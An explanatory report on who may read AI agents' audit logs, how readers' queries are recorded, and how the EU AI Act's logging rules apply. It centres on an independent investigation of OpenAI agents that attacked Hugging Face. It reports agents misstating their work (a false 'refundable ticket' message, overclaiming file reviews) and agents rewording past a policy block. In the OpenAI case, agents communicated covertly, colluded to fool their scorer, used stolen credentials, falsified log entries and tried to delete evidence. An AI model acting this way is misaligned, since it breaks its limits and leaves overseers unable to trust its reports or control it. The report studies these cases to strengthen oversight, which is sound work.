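# Regulator and auditor access to AI agent logs: who may read them, how the reading is recorded, and who checks the readers

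## What an AI agent's audit trail contains and who asks to read it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, filling in web forms or paying for things. The software around the agent automatically records events in logs as they happen. Regulators checking that companies obey the law, auditors testing what companies claim, and the people for whom the agents act all want to read these logs, because the logs can show what an agent did and on whose authority. The logs also hold personal data, trade secrets and evidence against the company that keeps them, so rules on access have to settle who may read them, how much they may read, and who checks the readers.

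### One booking, entry by entry

Suppose that Ana, who lives in Lisbon, has a hospital appointment in Vienna. She asks a travel company's agent for a refundable ticket costing at most €400. The company that developed the system and put it on the market is its provider. The travel company, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. The run takes two minutes and might leave these entries:

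| Time | Entry | Content | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00:04 | Instruction | Refundable flight to Vienna, under €400, in time for the hospital on Thursday | Agent's software |
| 09:00:09 | Permission | One ticket for Ana, up to €400, valid until noon | Payment service |
| 09:00:15 | Tool call | Search flights, Lisbon to Vienna, Wednesday | Agent's software |
| 09:00:17 | Result | Eleven fares; the cheapest refundable one costs €455 | Agent's software |
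| 09:00:31 | Tool call | Pay €455 | Agent's software |
| 09:00:32 | Result | Refused, over the limit | Agent's software, payment service |
| 09:00:50 | Written reasoning | The €389 fare allows changes for a fee, which should be close enough | Agent's software |
| 09:01:40 | Approval | Ana presses "confirm" beside "Vienna, Wednesday, €389" | Agent's software |
| 09:01:44 | Tool call | Pay €389, with card and passport details | Agent's software |
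| 09:01:47 | Result | Booking reference; fare not refundable | Agent's software, payment service, airline |
| 09:01:55 | Final message | Your refundable ticket is booked | Agent's software |

The entries from the agent's software make up the transcript, the full record of one run. Most of them match the fields that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends: the instruction behind each action, whether anyone approved it, the permission's limits and duration, and each tool's inputs and outputs.

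An auditor needs the record of the refused payment, even though it looks like clutter. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first e-mail is blocked by a policy check and whose reworded second attempt goes through. If the log keeps only the second attempt, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule or got around it. Ana's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because she confirmed a price and nothing beside the button mentioned refunds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a booking log may record a purchase without showing the traveller the cancellation terms beforehand.

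The airline's own log might not show that an agent was involved. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems that receive an agent's request often log it as if the user had made it. The paper proposes a credential that names both the person and the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents, goes further and calls for cryptographic proof of what the user intended.

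### When a log becomes an audit trail

Engineers keep operating logs to find faults. An audit trail is a set of logs kept so that someone other than the operator can later establish what happened, who did it and on whose authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction in its glossary, which defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities and an *audit trail* as a record good enough to reconstruct the events around an operation from beginning to result.

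An audit trail differs from an ordinary log largely because it includes human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends storing approvals, waivers and the reasons for them with the technical data, because companies now scatter them across configuration files and email threads. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also distinguishes the two, stating that "Audit is not logging tagged for compliance."

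Public work on AI agents mostly addresses engineers' needs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it concerned AI design in general. One person did most of the classification, and the counts leave out any controls that companies have not published.

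Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from evidence, auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, and accountability is the resulting ability to judge whether the system complied and who was responsible. An auditor has to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. A single missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was broken. If the travel company's log leaves out fare conditions, an auditor can't tell from the other entries whether the agent bought what Ana asked for. The correct verdict is then "undecidable" rather than "compliant".

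A meeting of AI scientists, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten international principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. Agent developers must build the logging, including a view for users, and deployers must protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them must keep the trail coherent.

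Storage and checking time are weak reasons not to do this, at least on a small scale. *Soei* (2026) reports compressing five months of one developer's agent activity into 15 megabytes of tamper-evident records, which let a checker detect later changes or deletions. Checking the whole file took a third of a second.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The last entry in Ana's run is false, and such entries are common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Even though seeing one line unique to a file counted as opening it, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the user, 52.8% by claiming to be complete and the rest by not mentioning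 the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Nobody had pressured the agents to lie, and the jobs were feasible.

Other studies have found the same misreporting outside file reviews. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 cases in which users reported that agents had misstated what they had done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong branch of a project, where the people waiting for it would not find it.

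An investigator who reads the transcript instead of the summary still has to trust the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, because the harness also writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. Its files lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, yet they looked orderly.

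Sealing the record does not solve this problem. Dai and colleagues made a different harness falsify its record while writing it, and the record passed its hash-chain check every time, because a hash chain exposes only later edits. Careful reading helps only a little. Three AI models read records in which the researchers had altered one passage. Two of them flagged 49% of the altered copies. The third flagged 85%, but also flagged 42% of the untouched ones. A human panel caught 37% of the alterations. When the researchers compared each record with a ledger kept outside the harness, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

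*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why a second writer matters. An agent that makes only permitted payments produces the same log as one that makes those payments plus a forbidden one it leaves out. No check of the log alone can therefore establish that every payment had permission. Disproving that is easier, because one authenticated violation is enough. In the paper's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external e-mail. The mail gateway recorded one delivery for which the agent had logged a click on "confirm", but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on file. If that server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.

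Ana is better placed than many users because the payment service and the airline each kept a record that the agent did not write. Together, these records establish the price and the fare conditions, but not what she understood when she pressed the button.

### Regulators, auditors and account holders

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand records or access. It would care less about Ana's ticket than about whether the travel company's agent regularly buys the wrong fare, and whether the company knew. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, lists similar concerns for finance in *GenAI*: agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's authority, chains of steps that are hard to trace, and careless handling of sensitive data.

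An external auditor belongs to neither the company nor the government, and examines the company and reports the findings. The auditor usually tests a claim, such as "our agents never exceed a spending limit", and logs alone are seldom enough for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for companies to also give auditors access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Some audits start from an event, such as when outside investigators studied how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

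The account holder is the person or organisation the agent acts for, or a representative they have named. Ana wants to know what the agent bought, whether she can still cancel, and perhaps who else has read about her hospital visit. Shi and DiFranzo would give each kind of reader a different view of the same action, with one identifier linking the views so that they stay consistent. They also include people who never used the agent but are affected by its actions, such as a second passenger on a cancelled booking, and who rarely get any view.

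### What a reader can do with the records

Two minutes of Ana's audit trail contain her passport number, her card details, her whereabouts on a Wednesday night and a hint about her health. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent, which is dangerous enough to need an audit trail, but whose trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Logs also contain credentials for other systems. *Soei* found strings resembling passwords or access tokens in the raw logs of 16 of 45 sessions, partly because agents repeat secrets in their own messages. AI companies also worry about leaks, theft and sabotage, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on company premises or on devices the company monitors.

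Redaction, the removal of material before others see it, can make a trace less useful for diagnosis and still leave customers identifiable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen ways of preparing traces for an outside engineer, using workflows run on invented customers' data with planted faults such as returning the wrong customer's records. Deleting e-mail addresses and similar patterns cut the diagnostic program's successes from 210 of 210 faulty cases to 140, and an attacker who decoded what was left could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 runs. Handing over only the result of the comparison, for example "none of these rows belong to the customer requested", without the names, worked much better. The program succeeded in all 210 cases and the same attack identified nobody. But an attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could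 identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, until the researchers removed some of the counts. In Ana's case, a regulator might need only the fact that the fare bought did not match the fare requested.

Some readers of audit trails will search for people they have no legitimate reason to look up. Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of number-plate cameras that thousands of police agencies can search. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better...*, cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the network, many to track partners, former partners or relatives. A reader of AI agents' audit trails could track people through their travel bookings, or look up a rival firm's purchases.

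The defence against misuse by readers is a query log, which records what they searched for and opened. Police in Savannah, Georgia, learned of misuse through Flock's audit function and dismissed six employees. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, lists a Florida case in which reporters noticed odd patterns in a department's audit data. The authorities then arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

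Query logs can themselves expose sensitive information. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several police departments released theirs under public records laws without removing the number plates, which exposed active investigations by other departments. A campaign website made the data searchable, including more than 2.3 million plates. Flock then decided to remove officers' names, the plates and the written reasons for searches from the logs it shares across its network, according to an e-mail quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search Activity*. This protects investigations, but it also prevents anyone reading those logs from spotting an officer who searches for the same plate 300 times.

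The same conflict arises with AI agents. A log of an investigator's queries protects the people in the records, but whoever keeps it can see what the investigator is looking for. If the travel company keeps it, the company can see that a regulator has spent a week on refunds and prepare its defence. If the regulator keeps it, the regulator is checking itself. If a third body keeps it, there is one more place from which it can leak.

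Any arrangement for reading audit trails therefore has to answer five questions:

1. Who gets in, and on what credential? A credential is proof, checkable by a machine, of who a reader is and what they may see. For auditors it may rest on accreditation, a recognised body's confirmation that they are competent, independent and able to keep secrets.
2. What is the scope of access: which records, which dates, for what purpose and for how long?
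3. Does the system log the readers' own queries?
4. Who holds the query log, and who reviews it?
5. What happens to a reader who misuses access?

Flock's changes of August 2026 address several of these questions for its cameras. Officers must enter a case code before each search, and the standard retention period falls from 30 days to seven. By January 2027 every police customer must use a tool that flags abnormal searching and locks the user out until an internal review. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that the changes do not change the answer to the first question, because police officers still decide whom to search for and when. Frommer wants judges to decide that through warrants.

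## METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, using part of the store that supplied their software packages as a message board. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together to fool the program that would score them. On 11 July this grew into an attack on Hugging Face by some 700 agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) that at least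 a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI's computers held the evidence, which consisted of the agents' messages, their actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Outside researchers could read it only with OpenAI's permission.

### How three outsiders got in

By 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report after a review with external advisors, but had given no date. On 28 July METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate such incidents. METR agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, and that evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's offices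 with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt was working for METR under contract. The three were already reading transcripts under those terms by 30 July, when, as MeriTalk reported, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for a government investigation with independent auditors.

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate its agents, but they did not need accreditation. METR had already assessed risks at OpenAI and three other AI companies that spring.

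METR took no payment, as is its standing policy, but in six days it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. That is small beside the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced in August, so it is hard to see the credits as a bribe. METR's dependence on AI companies for access is a more serious worry. METR acknowledges on its website that its evaluations, research and engineering all use access and tokens that these companies provide. A company that dislikes a finding can stop providing them.

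### Seven questions, eighteen days

The agreement confined the investigators to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did the reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of a model work together?
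7. Did the ExploitGym tasks themselves contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions to be included. The other six have close counterparts in METR's July proposal, but the agreement left out three other topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded three topics that a regulator would probably have started with: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

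OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's timeline support the end date. The agreement did not cover checking the start date, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The limits mattered because the trouble extended beyond those eighteen days. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events. OpenAI also wrote a report on the incident, drawing partly on the outside investigators' findings, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to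 check it.

### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and each time they could read more and read it faster.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Processing limit, tokens a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then some 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
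| 15–16 August | A further 1,196, partly overlapping; about 1,300 in all | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The processing limit determined how much of the record the investigators could examine. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, though OpenAI redacted the exact lengths. If the average were four million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read one transcript. A model would need a little over two hours to read all 1,300 once at the first limit, and 13 minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve complete passes, searching for a different kind of behaviour in each, and ran many smaller searches.

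How OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as how many it provided. It assembled the set of 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to trace a break-in, but it tends to miss agents that helped plan one and then did something else. In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because the full set of message-board entries had reached them late on the last day. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader collection and offered to proceed without it if they could state the gap plainly. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that the collection would need substantial extra time.

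After the second visit, the investigators reported that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and prepared a fuller set. It used a simple text search, similar to one the investigators had outlined, to find every ExploitGym transcript from the two models and the relevant week that contained the message board's address. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators had read by the end contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators learned this only on the third visit, so the published account would have lacked the finding if OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned.

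Throughout the investigation, the investigators could not look through OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could rerun a situation to see whether the behaviour recurred.

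The message-board data came from about 20 million files and directories. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million entries that had the prefix agents used to mark messages, and reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files from them. Together with an OpenAI researcher, they examined samples of the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that those entries were not deliberate communication.

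The transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not restore them in the time available. The investigators instead estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company assembled the datasets.

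### Tracing a hundred messages

Anyone who reads logs selected by a company needs to check whether the company left anything out. The investigators had two records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts, and used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete. If they were, one of them should show each message on the board being written.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the agents found that action for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found it for six. From this, the investigators learned that they were missing most of the relevant activity.

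Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the larger set during the third visit. The search found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because the agent's computing environment had been reset and part of the record was lost. It found no author for the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

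Finding 93 in a sample of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97% for the true share. A separate estimate, that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, fits the higher part of that range. The test was good enough to show that the original set was missing two-thirds of its contents and that its replacement was nearly complete.

It could not detect a message missing from the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. OpenAI says agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting it by 19 July, which would have made deleting messages fairly easy. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought significant tampering unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised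 messages in the package store, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully.

Both records came from OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. Their test would probably have caught a careless omission, but a company could have passed it by removing the same episode from both records. Any log has this weakness if no independent party keeps a second one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed anything in this way.

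### Reading the logs with OpenAI's own model

The three investigators could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking material because they had interfered with the analysis. Copies of the model searched the transcripts, often directing further copies, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

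The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was awkward because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied, particularly because it was reading many pages about agents colluding. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have recognised one.

The investigators caught some ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and no one noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed falsified entries that a later search found.

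The model's analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the write-up, wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

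Some of the headline findings depend on automated reading of the transcripts. Early accounts, including a commentary in Fortune (2026), stated that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that most of them were looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked, a correction missing from OpenAI's own first account. This conclusion rests partly on labels that analysis agents attached to the transcripts of 100 attackers. In those labels, the main motive was the scorer for about 60 attackers and answers or other agents' transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and thought that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from an automated search, but an error of a few dozen in that figure would change little.

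Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, described a paradox in which investigating powerful AI may require more AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the case as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and judged that the result fell short of what people had hoped. The investigators' own view was more mixed. They thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors made by the model they used, but that the job would have been completely infeasible without it. A model from a different developer might have been less likely to sympathise with the agents, since they would not have been copies of it, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's confidential records.

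### What OpenAI could learn from the queries

Judging by how the investigators worked, OpenAI probably holds, or could have kept, a detailed record of what they looked for. They ran their searches through OpenAI's model, under limits that OpenAI set, and used credits that someone had to count. They also wrote part of their first draft on site, and OpenAI later sent it to their outside accounts, which suggests that they wrote it on the company's systems. A prompt that tells a model to find agents deceiving humans reveals more about an investigator's suspicions than a keyword search does. None of this shows that OpenAI stored the prompts or that anyone there read them.

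The exposure probably did little harm in this investigation, because OpenAI had agreed on the questions in advance, its staff were helping to find the data, and it saw every draft. The same exposure would matter far more to a regulator that suspected the company of hiding something.

The unredacted transcripts probably contained other people's secrets, because the agents had used stolen Hugging Face credentials and broken into a computing environment belonging to another company's customer, where they found access to an e-mail account. Those people could learn whether a reader had searched for their secrets only if someone other than OpenAI and METR could inspect the query log. The agreement was between OpenAI and the investigators, and Hugging Face had no part in deciding what the investigators could open.

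OpenAI had a good reason to keep the records on its premises, because attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and ran up charges for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it regarded both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

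### What OpenAI could take out

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published text. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The two sides passed drafts back and forth from 1 August until OpenAI sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August. They published separate reports on 26 August.

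Some cuts concerned trade secrets, such as how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They admit that some of the originals puzzled them, and in at least one place they left out a paraphrase to avoid sounding more certain than they were about what the original meant. Readers can still follow the argument, but they cannot check the interpretation of passages they see only in paraphrase.

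To guard against misleading redactions, the investigators state at the top of the document that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is useful because it commits them to a claim about material that only they and OpenAI have seen. However, the investigators still decide what counts as important, and they want OpenAI to invite them back.

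### Consent or compulsion

The critics' main complaint is that the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. The August commentary in Fortune argued that if AI companies had kept quiet about their agents' hacking, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what had happened or required disclosure. That slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and went to the FBI. But Hugging Face could not see the message board or the agents' reasoning, which were both needed to explain the attack.

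Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, similarly wrote in an opinion article quoted by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employs people able to examine the systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can issue subpoenas. The European Commission can already demand information from providers of large AI models.

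An investigator with those powers could have set its own dates, traced the agents' activity in OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, and perhaps required OpenAI to preserve the main model so that outsiders could test it. It could also have published without letting OpenAI edit the text, although trade-secret law would still have protected some details.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This concern influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they still stand by their substantive claims.

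The footnote is candid, but it is also the best evidence for the critics, because a reader cannot tell which sentences the investigators softened or by how much. OpenAI did hand over extra transcripts that made its own position look worse. They showed the falsified entries and much more coordination among agents than the investigators had been able to establish before. A company answering a subpoena might have supplied only the transcripts it named, and the investigators did not know at the start which ones they needed. That is a reason to have both cooperative staff and legal powers, as crash investigators do. It does not justify letting a company decide that an incident gets no outside investigation.

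### The access METR asked for

METR's July proposal, as The Decoder reported it, set a much higher standard than the August investigation met. AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations;
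- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested retraining the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It accepted that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

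OpenAI granted the interviews and, by the third visit, nearly complete transcripts for the chosen dates. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model that had caused most of the damage, and their remit did not include the training data. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did but could say little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

On 6 October, in a post it lists as *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. Access to logs is less useful if the agents under investigation can alter them before investigators read them, which explains the interest in designs that keep logs out of an agent's reach.

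Nine days later Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, though METR's access rests on an agreement with the company rather than on legal authority.

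### Who controls the published text

Publication terms changed a good deal during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and much non-public information with METR.

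| | Frontier Risk Report, May | OpenAI investigation, August | Anthropic arrangement, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's power over publication | No right to approve the public report, but could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Could edit out non-public information before publication | No veto |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
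| What readers learn about removals | METR flags those it considers highly relevant to its conclusions | A statement on whether important information is missing, and notes worded with OpenAI | METR may describe the removals and say whether it thinks them justified |

Under the May terms, any of the four companies could have withdrawn if it expected an unfavourable private assessment, and the public would never have known that it had taken part. This deserves more attention than the lack of a veto. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits after their comments. It acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, had avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR also wrote that it had not designed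 the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Anthropic's terms fix the weakest point in both earlier arrangements by letting METR say publicly when it thinks a redaction has no good reason, as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. Before redacting an embarrassing passage, the company has to consider that a public complaint could also embarrass it. METR will still have to decide how often to complain about a company that issued the laptops its team uses, and Anthropic can presumably see what the team opens on them.

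## Access to the logs of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

METR could read AI companies' records only because the companies agreed. The European Union's AI Act will let public authorities demand logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. For recruitment and most other high-risk uses, the logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

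The authorities' general powers of inspection have applied since August 2026, but until the later dates, a company whose recruitment agent keeps no logs does not break the Act's logging rules.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Providers often replace the models behind their agents, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change, which the Omnibus does not settle.

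### Which agents count as high-risk

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends much more on the purpose its provider intends than on how independently it acts. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers agents that filter job applications or monitor employees' performance. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product.

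Ana's travel agent is not high-risk, and neither is an ordinary coding agent, so the Act's logging articles do not require anyone to keep their logs. These articles also do not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market. The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92.

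A provider can argue that an agent in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The argument fails if the agent profiles people, as almost any agent that ranks applicants does. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If an employer uses an office assistant sold for e-mail and scheduling to rank job applicants, the employer may legally become the provider, with the provider's duties, while the logs stay on the seller's cloud. The seller normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to meet that condition.

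### Recording, keeping and handing over

Article 12 (reproduced with the new dates at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in daily use.

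The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out for itself which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention written reasoning, refused tool calls or the user's instructions, all of which mattered in Ana's case.

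*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a full log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody really exercised. A log may show that a recruiter approved a shortlist but not whether she had looked at the applications.

Under Article 19, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26. Six months is a short time for detecting hiring discrimination, which may become visible only after several rounds of hiring.

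Under Article 21, a provider that receives a "reasoned request" from an authority must supply the documents that show the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also give the authority access to the logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The duties to keep logs have the same limit.

The Act does not define control. If an employer runs the software on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to hand over. If the software runs on the provider's cloud, the contract may still state that the customer controls the data. Each company could then say that the other controls the logs, so an authority would be wise to ask both for them at once.

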